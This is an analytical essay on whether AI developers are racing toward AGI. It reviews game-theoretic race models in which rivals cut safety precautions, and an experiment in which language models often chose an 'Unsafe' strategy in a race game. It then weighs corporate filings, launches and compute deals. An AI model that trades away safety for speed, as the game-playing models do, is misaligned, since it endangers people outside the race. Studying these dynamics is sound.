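Microsoft's reports to investors concentrate on what it sells. Revenue at Azure, its cloud division, grew by 48% to $33.2 billion in the quarter to September 2026. In April, investors worried about how few users of its Office software were paying for the Copilot assistant. Neither figure measures how much Suleyman's team spends, and Azure could have a successful quarter just by renting out machines and other companies' models.

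Amazon has had a division with AGI in its name since 2023. The division develops the company's Nova models. In December 2025 Amazon combined this work with its chip design and quantum computing under Peter DeSantis, a senior executive from its cloud business. Combining them makes sense for a company that wants cheaper AI to sell through its cloud, so we can infer little from it about how close Amazon is trying to get to AGI. Amazon's upgraded voice assistant, Alexa+, uses Anthropic's Claude as well as Nova.

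On Epoch AI's rough figures, Amazon's partner Anthropic used about 58% of the capacity of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. Some of Amazon's $220 billion therefore supports frontier research at Anthropic, and counting it all as spending on Amazon's own AGI project would be a serious mistake. Adding Amazon's capital spending to Anthropic's computing bill would count some of the same machines twice.

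### Did the reorganisations move effort to general models?

Some research probably did lose ground at Google and Meta, but much of it was exploratory research rather than work on narrow systems. At Meta, Yann LeCun wanted to build machines that learn how the physical world works, because he doubted that language models would lead to human-level intelligence. David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. He left in 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion. Like Jerry Tworek at OpenAI, LeCun and Silver had other ideas about how to reach general intelligence.

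The evidence that narrow work shrank is much weaker. DeepMind released AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of changes in DNA, in June 2025, well after Gemini had become its priority. Hassabis plans to spend more time on Isomorphic Labs, where he remains chief executive. Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, left with three colleagues to found Discovery Loop, which will study machine learning, science and engineering. Google became a founding investor and agreed to provide computing. If more scientific work moves into separate companies like these, DeepMind will look more focused on general models even if Alphabet supports as much science as before.

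Google DeepMind also lost John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, to Anthropic in June 2026. He may have expected general models to be the better tool for science, or Anthropic may have made him a better offer before its share sale.

General models have also started to do jobs that once needed specialised systems. In 2024 DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with two systems built for mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. A year later it reached the gold standard with a version of Gemini. AlphaEvolve, from 2025, has the narrow purpose of writing and improving algorithms for a particular problem, but its main component is Gemini, a general model. Even the medical system that Suleyman gives as an example of specialised superintelligence coordinates general models, and achieved its best result with one from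 OpenAI.

The same change makes the computing figures harder to interpret. Epoch AI counts the Gemini-written summaries in Google Search as part of DeepMind's share. Google has put more AI into search to keep people from leaving for chatbots, even though searches in its AI Mode earn less from advertising. As Gemini handles more of Google Search, DeepMind's share of Google's computers will rise whether or not DeepMind does more research.

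## What do models of technology races predict?

Large budgets alone can't show that AI developers are racing. We also need to know how rivals in a race would behave, which economists have studied since at least the 1970s. They have found that competition speeds up innovation in some conditions and discourages it in others, as Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recount in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Models of AI races add the possibility that the winner causes a disaster.

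Researchers who model technology races mostly assume that the rivals share a goal and that being first brings a large advantage. They then work out whether the rivals would speed up in response to one another and give up safety to do so.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, meaning its skill at building AI, and chooses a level of caution, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus caution wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

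Each team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e), because the leader's AI is safe with probability s. To win instead, the follower must be less careful than the leader by slightly more than Δ, so its own AI would be safe with a probability just under s − Δ. The follower is indifferent between these options when

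s(1 − e) = s − Δ

This simplifies to s = Δ/e, the formula Armstrong and colleagues give for the level of caution the leader chooses. If the leader were more careful, the follower would gain by cutting its precautions and overtaking, and being less careful would add to the danger without improving the leader's chance of winning. A leader whose lead is at least as large as e can be completely safe without being overtaken.

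For example, if the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader sets s = 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower's expected payoff is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it concedes and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 if it overtakes, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If enmity is 1, the leader sets s = 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

The leader wins in both cases, but the threat of being overtaken makes it less cautious. The follower must keep its caution down to the leader's caution minus the gap (s − Δ), or 0.2 in the first case, because otherwise the leader could be more careful and still win. If the gap widened to 0.4, the leader's caution would rise to 0.8 and the follower's to 0.4.

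### Why more information can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's. They draw capabilities at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, capability matters more to winning than cutting corners does.

With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the formulas give a 0% chance of disaster if nobody knows anything, 33% if each team knows its own capability, and 42% if all capabilities are public. For a team that knows nothing, giving up some safety would only modestly improve its chance of winning, which isn't worth it at these values. When capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival knows it is in danger of losing and cuts its precautions sharply. A leader with a large lead stays completely safe, as it would have without the information.

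Private information can be more dangerous than public information. If e and µ are both 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50% with no information, 67% with public information and 78% with private information. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can undermine the trust rivals need to reach an agreement, so their result is a poor argument for hiding everything.

"Racing to the Precipice" described real teams in 2013 as close to the case in which no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now publish benchmark scores when they release a model, which brings them closer to the case in which every team's capabilities are public. They still don't know how far any of them is from AGI.

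Additional competitors usually increase the danger. With no information about capabilities, e = 1 and µ = 2, two teams would be completely safe, but five would each choose a safety level of s = 0.4. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

### Two countries in a prisoner's dilemma

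*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, models a race between two countries rather than companies. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace with less attention to risk. The first to build AGI receives a benefit, A, and the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If only one country accelerates, the other has a chance x, below one half, of coming first. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm, c, such as an uncontrolled AI or a war.

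Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − x, which gives it an expected benefit of (0.5 − x)(A − B) before subtracting c. If this benefit is greater than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. If the benefit is smaller than c, they are in a coordination game, in which neither has a reason to accelerate as long as the other doesn't.

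Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, so that accelerating is worth 1.6. If the cost of accelerating is 1, each country can expect 6 when both hold back, 5 when both accelerate, and 6.6 when it alone accelerates. Both therefore accelerate. If the cost is 3, a country that accelerates alone can expect only 4.6, so when both hold back, neither gains by accelerating.

But in either case, it is stable for both countries to accelerate. Once its rival has accelerated, a country faces the danger anyway and might as well improve its chance of winning. Cooperation therefore depends on each country believing that the other is holding back, however great the danger, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification so strongly.

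This conclusion assumes that two accelerating countries are no more dangerous than one. If the second country's acceleration added enough danger, that country would do better to hold back even while its rival accelerated. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing this assumption would produce a different game.

In a second version, the countries choose repeatedly, and AGI has some chance of arriving in each round. Until it does, they earn returns from ordinary progress in AI. Cooperation becomes harder in this version as AGI seems closer. If the cost is 1 in the example above and each country sticks to one pace, restraint is stable only if it earns more per round than accelerating alone. The difference must be at least 0.07 if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, and at least 0.6 if the chance is 50%.

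Either country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other breaks an agreement. When AGI is distant, this threat can sustain cooperation as long as the countries do better each round when both hold back than when both accelerate.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, is more pessimistic about repeated play. In his simplest game, the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, and playing the game repeatedly makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible when he adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

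### Short races and long ones

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates 100 developers who race in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategies do well. It does not assume that rivals reason their way to the best strategy. A developer can always be safe, always be unsafe, or start safe and then copy its rival's last move.

Developers earn a small benefit each round, and the first to finish all the rounds wins a large prize. Unsafe developers work v times as fast as safe ones and save the cost of precautions, but with probability p they suffer a setback that wipes out their earnings. They may also be caught skipping precautions, in which case they earn nothing for that round.

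In a short race, the prize matters far more than the benefits along the way. If everyone is unsafe, they finish v times as fast but keep their winnings with probability 1 − p. The group is therefore better off being safe when v(1 − p) is less than 1, or in other words when

p > 1 − 1/v

Developers who copy successful rivals settle on safety only when p > 1 − 1/(3v). This threshold is higher because an unsafe developer competing against a safe one takes the whole prize instead of sharing it.

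If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, developers choose safety without any regulation when the risk of a setback is above about 78%. Between about 33% and 78%, they would all be better off if everyone worked safely, but unsafe work spreads among them. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation would help in this range and could do harm below it, where speed benefits everyone in the model.

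That last conclusion should not be applied to catastrophic risks. Han and colleagues find that the thresholds stay the same when the developers share the damage from a setback, but they measure welfare by the developers' average earnings. That average excludes people outside the race, who might suffer most from a disaster.

In a long race, the benefits of each round outweigh the distant prize, so safe developers become the majority at levels of risk that would favour unsafe ones in a short race. In such a race, copying a rival's last move works especially well when unsafe developers are unlikely to be caught. It makes almost no difference in a short race, because someone wins the prize before retaliation can hurt the rival.

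### How people played the race

Fernández Domingos and Han turned this kind of model into an online game. They recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338, just over half of whom were from South Africa and Poland. Each participant played a company competing against one other company. In every round, both chose between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round.

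The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But winners could lose everything they had earned in the game. The probability of this loss was the share of their choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In a game of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 units. Two who always chose Unsafe could each expect to earn about 61 units at a maximum risk of 10%, 27 at 60%, and 7 at 90%. Pairs in the two riskier groups would therefore earn much more on average if both players always chose Safe than if both always chose Unsafe. But after the first round, players in each of these groups still chose Unsafe about 56% of the time, compared with 64% in the 10% group.

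Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would affect how they played. Neither prediction held up. The researchers added the 10% group later and found their other results by exploring the data.

The strongest of these results concerns imitation. In the simpler analyses, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just chosen it, which is like going from a 50% chance to 70%. The analysis planned in advance also accounted for some pairs being riskier than others throughout. In that analysis, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds by only about 1.3 for a player who had just been safe, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

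The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third (p = 0.048). This effect was no longer significant when Fernández Domingos and Han left players' first-round choices out of the analysis (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were behind were estimated to be slightly less likely to choose it again.

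The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it can show how people behave during a race but not whether the race made them reckless. Participants risked only their own small winnings, whereas an AI developer could harm people who had no part in its decision.

### Language models as players

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the models chose Unsafe between 17% and 83% of the time, compared with 56% for people. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54% of the time, but its choices depended much less than people's on what the rival had just done.

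Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three to five players, using two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that risk should rise with the number of competitors, but these races are a poor test of that because the payoffs changed along with the number of players.

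Language models may also have trouble following the game. Pham and colleagues separately tested Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model that was not one of the seven. Its answers were correct 97% of the time on the rules but only 22% of the time on how a move changed the state of the race. Telling a model to act as a cautious or a daring executive changed its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. These results are therefore mostly evidence about prompts, and are very weak evidence about how the companies that build the models behave.

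People's choices also fit the theory poorly. In Pham and colleagues' reconstruction, the main version of Fernández Domingos and Han's own evolutionary model predicts that players choose Unsafe 99% of the time at the lowest maximum risk, 98% when the maximum risk is 60%, and 2% when it is 90%. People's behaviour barely changed between 60% and 90%. The model fit better only when Fernández Domingos and Han assumed that players often act at random.

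### Three assumptions that may not hold

Most of the models have a single prize, but coming second may also be valuable. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) argues that competition between the United States and China will be more like a marathon to spread AI through the economy than a sprint to AGI. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage would make any lead short-lived. If they are right, coming second is worth nearly as much as coming first. In the two-country example, raising the second-place benefit from 2 to 8 cuts the gain from accelerating from 1.6 to 0.4. Mutual restraint would then be stable even at the lower cost of 1.

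The models also assume that a less careful developer goes faster. Abraham and colleagues point out that accidents could cause a public backlash and stall development. OpenAI's restrictions on its Astra models in August 2026 are an example of a possible danger slowing a developer down. The more often this happens, the less a developer gains by being less careful.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, and in the simpler of Abraham and colleagues' two games, developers decide only once. Real developers release new AI models every few months and can respond to what their rivals did last time. This could help them cooperate, but the returns companies earn along the way may discourage it. Because AI models go out of date so quickly, a company that accelerated alone could probably take customers from its rivals at once. Companies also can't easily punish a rival for breaking an agreement if they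 can't see what it is training.

### What each theory would lead us to observe

| Theory | When rivals hold back | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The leader is far ahead, or the rivals care little who wins | The leader drops precautions as a rival closes the gap and restores them when it pulls away |
| Abraham and colleagues | The expected harm outweighs the gain from speed, and each side trusts the other | Rivals who fear a disaster offer to slow down together and ask for verification; without trust, they accelerate |
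| Han and colleagues | The prize is distant, or recklessness is very likely to backfire | Precautions weaken as AGI seems closer |
| Fernández Domingos and Han | The rival has just held back | A developer drops a precaution soon after a rival does |
| Ordinary commercial rivalry | Customers or regulators reward caution | Companies spend where they expect a return, and a company that falls behind expects to catch up |

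Rising spending fits every row of the table, so the timing of changes in precautions is more useful evidence. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader becomes less careful because a rival is close, even if the rival has done nothing reckless. If developers behave like the participants in the experiment, they will relax their precautions mainly after seeing someone else do so.

Public calls for a slowdown are hard to interpret because rivals can sincerely want everyone to slow down in either a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would still accelerate if the others agreed to stop, but in a coordination game, each would keep the agreement as long as it could check that the others were keeping it too.

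## Do the developers act as if they were racing one another?

Two of the four tests for a race are whether developers believe that whoever comes first gains an advantage the others can't overcome, and whether they speed up because of what the others do. Statements to investors are the best public evidence of what developers believe. Launch dates, pay offers and orders for computing power are evidence of how they respond to rivals, though most of them have more than one explanation.

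### What Anthropic tells investors about falling behind

On thezvi's reading, Anthropic's prospectus claims that the company will lose to its rivals unless it "closes the loop" by getting AI to automate AI research. This is more unusual than the warning in almost every prospectus that competitors may take customers.

"Lose" could mean falling behind temporarily or permanently. If rivals automated their research and Anthropic didn't, Anthropic's models would soon be worse than theirs and customers would leave. That is a strong reason to automate, but Anthropic could do so a few months after its rivals and still recover. Anthropic meets the test for a race only if it believes that automation turns a small lead into a permanent one.

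Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments, includes a threshold called "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Anthropic meets it by expecting or observing progress at roughly double the usual pace, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. In the version of the prospectus filed on 2 November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this definition, Rijo reports. Eight days later, it indicated that it should treat the threshold as reached, according to Playtech, which was relaying a Gizmodo report. There is no evidence so far that Anthropic has a system that can improve itself without people.

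Suppose Anthropic is two months ahead of a rival when its pace doubles, and the rival's pace doubles when it reaches the same point two months later. In those two months, Anthropic makes four months' worth of progress at the old pace, so the gap in ability grows from two months' worth of progress to four. But the rival now moves twice as fast too and can cover that gap in two months, so it is still two months behind.

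If progress kept accelerating, the gap in ability would keep growing, and the leader might use its lead to shut the rival out. A single doubling would not have that effect. The prospectus is therefore good evidence that Anthropic thinks it must automate research to survive, but weaker evidence that it thinks only the first company to do so will survive.

The founders also accept in a letter to investors that developing AI safely may require a slower pace, especially when AI itself is driving progress. But thezvi takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. The company seems to believe that it would lose out by slowing down alone, but it hasn't taken a position on whether the loss would be permanent.

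David Hsu, who studies technology and entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic is asking investors to "fund a race to more autonomous AI". The company does plan to build more autonomous AI, but "race" is Hsu's word, and automating research would make sense even for a company with no close competitor.

### Fear of spending too little

Other executives have justified their spending by citing the risk of being late. On a podcast in September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that Meta faced a greater risk if it built too slowly and was out of position when superintelligence arrived. This view is close to the belief that defines a race. Meta can hold it more easily than most companies because its core business could use the spare chips.

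Sam Altman gave a more commercial reason that November. OpenAI was by then planning to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years, and he wrote on X that having too little computing power was a bigger and more likely risk than having too much. One of his reasons was that OpenAI already had to limit how much customers could use its products. A company that had to do this would want more computing power whether or not it was trying to build AGI.

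Dario Amodei has described the opposite danger, of buying too much computing power. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that Anthropic could go bankrupt if it bought as much as the most optimistic forecasts justified and revenue arrived a year late. Someone who thought second place was worthless might accept that risk. Amodei said he was limiting purchases for that reason, which suggests he wanted Anthropic to survive a few slow years and keep competing.

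### How long a lead lasts

So far, leads have been short. Epoch AI counted 17 changes of lead between February 2024 and June 2026 on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. Some of these changes may mean little, because the gap between two models can be too small for the index to measure reliably.

Seven weeks is also too short for a rival to respond to a new model by training a better one from scratch, so most of the models that took the lead must have been in development before the model they overtook appeared. We would therefore expect the lead to change often among several well-funded companies working on similar schedules, even if none of them reacted to the others. A company can still react within seven weeks by launching sooner, cutting prices or moving staff.

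Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 show what a company can lose by falling behind for a few months. thezvi believes that it struggled against OpenAI and others that quarter, partly because users disliked several of its models. Judging by the prospectus, its revenue had grown by about 144% in the second quarter. In the third it grew by 47%, which is still fast for almost any company, and a shortage of computing power may have caused some of the slowdown. In September Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which thezvi considers clearly the best model available, and he expects growth to recover.

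This is ordinary rivalry, in which a company with a weaker model sells less until it has a better one. A later lead could still be permanent, because no company had fully automated its research during these years. But anyone who expects the next lead to be permanent has to explain why it will differ from the previous 17.

### From Gemini 3 to "code red"

The best-documented response by one developer to another began on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro.

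| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.1 |
| 18 November | Google releases Gemini 3 Pro and adds it to its search engine on the same day |
| 20 November | The Information reports a memo in which Altman warns staff that Google's progress may hurt OpenAI for a while |
| 24 November | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 1 December | Altman declares a "code red" in another memo to staff |
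| 11 December | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 |

According to The Information and The Wall Street Journal, Altman used the second memo to tell staff to concentrate on ChatGPT. He wanted it to be faster, more reliable, better at adapting to each user and able to answer a wider range of questions. He encouraged employees to move temporarily to the teams doing this work. To make room, OpenAI delayed its plans for advertising, agents for shopping and health, and Pulse, a feature that prepares a personal briefing for each user. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Altman had also told staff to pause side projects such as Sora for eight weeks.

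The Verge reported that competition led OpenAI to release GPT-5.2 earlier in December than it had planned. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, told reporters that the extra resources had helped but were not the reason for launching that week, and that the model had been in development for many months. She had an interest in making the launch look orderly, but she was probably right about the development, since the 23 days between Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 are too few to train a frontier model. Google's launch seems to have affected only the timing of a model that OpenAI would have released anyway.

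OpenAI clearly sped up in response to a rival, but it moved people to ChatGPT rather than to a more ambitious attempt at AGI. Most of the work it put off was also commercial, and the delay was fairly short, since OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would begin testing adverts. It gave up a little revenue to keep its users, as a newspaper does when it cuts its price to match a competitor's.

In the earlier memo, however, Altman also wrote that most of the research team should stay focused on reaching superintelligence despite the short-term pressure, according to The Information. He may have meant to protect that work while the rest of the company defended ChatGPT. But the order to improve ChatGPT came less than two weeks later, and early the following year researchers told the Financial Times that they had struggled to get computing power for anything other than language models.

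### Launches on the same day

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of each other. Both companies promoted their models heavily to programmers. A simple calculation shows that same-day launches are weaker evidence of a contest to be first than they seem.

Suppose two companies each make ten notable launches a year, on working days chosen at random. With about 250 working days to choose from, the expected number of shared days is

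10 × 10 ÷ 250 = 0.4

and the chance of at least one is about 34%. Four companies form six pairs, which raises the chance of at least one shared day to about 90%. It would be odder if the leading developers never launched anything on the same day.

Launches within minutes of each other are rarer. If each company picked a random moment in an eight-hour day, two launches on the same day would fall within 15 minutes of each other only about 6% of the time. But American technology companies tend to make announcements in the morning, California time, and if both always launched within the same hour, the figure would be about 44%. The chance of a near-simultaneous launch therefore depends more on such habits than on anything to do with AGI. People also notice the coincidences and forget the many launches that happened on separate days.

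Stronger evidence would be a company changing its launch plans after learning of a rival's, as The Verge reported for GPT-5.2. Even then, the company may only be competing for publicity, because it can hold a finished model for two weeks or announce it three days early without speeding up its research.

In *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, Saini and Wang describe Opus 5.5 as an attempt to keep pace with OpenAI after the release of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic launched it 19 days after Astra, so it may have adjusted the date or the price in response, but it could not have built the model in that time. Launches can also be aimed at investors. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the day before it told investors what its shares would cost.

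### Bidding for researchers

Competition for staff is easier to trace, because a researcher who joins one laboratory usually leaves another. In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to recruit many of its rivals' best people for its new superintelligence unit. Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff $100 million signing bonuses. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that offers of that size were for a few senior roles and were not simply signing bonuses.

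Several researchers left OpenAI for Meta that June. Wired reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, then told staff the company was adjusting its pay, a direct response to a rival's move. Amodei, by contrast, said in an interview that Anthropic would not match Meta's offers to individual employees, because that would be unfair to equally skilled colleagues whom Meta happened not to contact.

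The companies' ordinary business can justify a surprising amount of this pay, so it does not prove that they expect an enormous and final prize. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. An employee who found a way to do the same work with 1% less would have saved it $99 million in three months. thezvi also quotes a figure from the prospectus of more than $6.6 million in annual revenue for each employee. A company with that much revenue per employee can afford to bid very high for the best people, as football clubs do even though they expect to play another season.

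Meta's recruiting shows that it thought it could catch up. It was well behind the leaders in 2025 and responded by spending more. If it had believed the leaders were about to win for good, it would have had little reason to hire a team that would need many months to release its first model.

### Anthropic's $900 billion of computing

Companies reserve computing power years ahead, so their contracts show more about their expectations than their launches do. Tom's Hardware added up the deals in Anthropic's October prospectus and got $782 billion to $807 billion. Anthropic had left its own total blank, so that sum mixed guaranteed minimums, upper limits and estimates. A week later the company gave its total as $895.4 billion, and by 10 November the figure was $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The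 company's total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under deals with no fixed dollar commitment, according to *Anthropic's S-1* in the National Law Review.

The payments run as late as 2045, so the $900 billion total overstates how much Anthropic is risking now. It owes $70.7 billion of that in the year to September 2027. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was running at about $68 billion a year, so it needs to keep growing but not to multiply its sales many times over. Its annual payments will then rise. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals alone will average about $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered the machines.

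Anthropic can't easily back out of its spending commitments. 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*, citing Reuters, reports an earlier count of at least $518 billion over ten years, about 80% of which Anthropic either had no right to cancel or had to pay whether or not it used the capacity. If demand stopped growing, these contracts could ruin the company, although it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

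But it is hard to find evidence in the contracts that developers are responding to rivals. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later. It already had more demand than it could serve, which alone would lead a company to order more machines. Rivals still matter because they want the same scarce chips, so a company that waits to see how demand develops may find that others have reserved the supply.

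The companies have also competed to raise money. Analysts argued that listing first could be decisive because investors may not be willing to buy into two such large share sales at once, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. This contest has a shared goal and an advantage in being first, but the goal is capital rather than AGI. Anthropic expected to receive about $84.6 billion from its share sale and a private sale to business partners. OpenAI had filed confidentially in June, but Altman said in September that it would not list in 2026, which let a rival list first. He gave AI safety as a reason, though there may have been others.

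### Rivals who supply and fund one another

Anthropic gets much of its computing power from companies that develop competing models.

| Rival | Its own models | What Anthropic has agreed to spend | Can Anthropic leave? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini | About $121.3 billion, to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaks the contract | Rijo; Tom's Hardware |
| SpaceX | Grok | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 | Tom's Hardware |
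| Amazon | Nova | At least $110 billion, to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract | Tom's Hardware |
| Microsoft | MAI | At least $44.9 billion, to May 2033 | Only for a serious breach or undelivered capacity | Tom's Hardware |

These four contracts could be worth nearly $400 billion. Anthropic also has equipment leases with Broadcom for about $161.2 billion of Google's chips. In one such arrangement, a separate company borrowed about $35 billion to buy the chips and leases them to Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

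Some developers also invest in their rivals and do business with them. Google and Amazon invested billions of dollars in Anthropic in its early years. According to Investor.bg's *Anthropic планира листване още през 2026 г*, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia announced in November 2025 that they would invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, after it had promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were also among the partners due to buy shares in the $26 billion private sale that accompanied Anthropic's listing. In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's revenue came through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms.

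If Google were certain that the first company to build AGI would dominate everyone else, Google would be reckless to sell Anthropic, a close competitor, the machines it needs to get there first. Google could use those machines for Gemini instead. It might be hedging, since it will profit from Anthropic's success if its own laboratory falls behind. But the hedge only works if shares in Anthropic would still be valuable after it won, and if Anthropic would still honour them. Google's cloud division also has its own customers and sales targets, so the company may not be following a single plan.

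SpaceX is the more surprising supplier, because it now owns xAI, which Elon Musk founded to compete directly with OpenAI and Google. SpaceX's prospectus listed a contract with Anthropic worth $1.25 billion a month. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, later deals will raise Anthropic's payments to about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once SpaceX has supplied all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. For now, SpaceX evidently values that income more than the extra models it could train on the same chips.

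Shared ownership also lowers what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, since an investor in Anthropic minds its success less than an outsider would. In their model, lower enmity lets the leader be more careful. But the effect could be small, because these investors have little say in what Anthropic does. Anthropic states on the cover of its prospectus that strategic business partners are the main holders of its Class N shares, which carry no votes except where the law requires them.

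### A race, a rivalry, or both

A pure race to AGI fits this evidence less well than the other two interpretations do. It would explain Zuckerberg's fear of building too late and Anthropic's plan to automate research. It is harder to reconcile with the "code red", in which OpenAI moved its staff to a consumer product, and harder still to reconcile with companies renting scarce chips to their competitors.

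Ordinary rivalry for customers explains far more: the launches, the pay, most of the computing contracts, and Anthropic's slower growth after users disliked its models. It explains less well what Anthropic told investors. The company said its survival depends on automating AI research, but also warned that the resulting progress could outrun "our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A company that only wanted to sell software would have reason to choose a less alarming plan.

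The developers could also be doing both, because the same models serve both aims. Amodei told Big Technology in 2025 (*The Making Of Dario Amodei*) that most of Anthropic's revenue came from other companies that used its models in their own products. A better model would bring in more of that revenue and help Anthropic's researchers build the next one. This reading is the most plausible of the three, but it is also the hardest to prove wrong, since almost any decision to improve a model would fit it. The useful evidence comes from decisions in which a company has to give up one aim for the other.

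When computing power was short, OpenAI had to choose between projects, and its researchers' accounts suggest that those close to ChatGPT usually got it. Anthropic gave most of its computing power to research while customers were waiting, but its models go out of date so quickly that this may also have been the better commercial choice. A clearer case would be a company that gave a large share of its chips for several years to research with no product in sight, and lost customers as a result.

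If a model becomes very good at AI research, its developer will also have to decide whether to sell it. Selling it would earn money, but rivals could use it to speed up their own work, so a company in a race would keep it for itself. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations, but its verification programmes are for cybersecurity and biomedical work, which suggests that it fears misuse. It sells Fable 5.2, a variant of the same underlying model, more widely. If a developer began to withhold a model only because of its skill at AI research, commercial rivalry would be a poor explanation.

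SpaceX rents computers to Anthropic, and from early 2027, once the initial periods of the contracts have ended, it can take them back on 90 days' notice. If SpaceX did so to train its own models, giving up $37 billion a year that Anthropic was still willing to pay, that would be better evidence of a race than anything SpaceX's executives have said.

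## Are Chinese developers in the same race?

Several Chinese companies say they are trying to build AGI, and their best models are some months behind the best American ones. There is much less evidence that China's government shares this aim, or that the two countries are racing to AGI. Two governments can compete over AI without either trying to build AGI first.

### What Chinese companies say they want

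DeepSeek, whose cheap reasoning model R1 alarmed American investors in January 2025, has been the most direct about its aim. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI and that it would focus on research rather than applications. He was also unhappy with China's place in the field. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AGI Race* quotes him as saying that China was one or two years behind, but that "the real gap is creativity and imitation".

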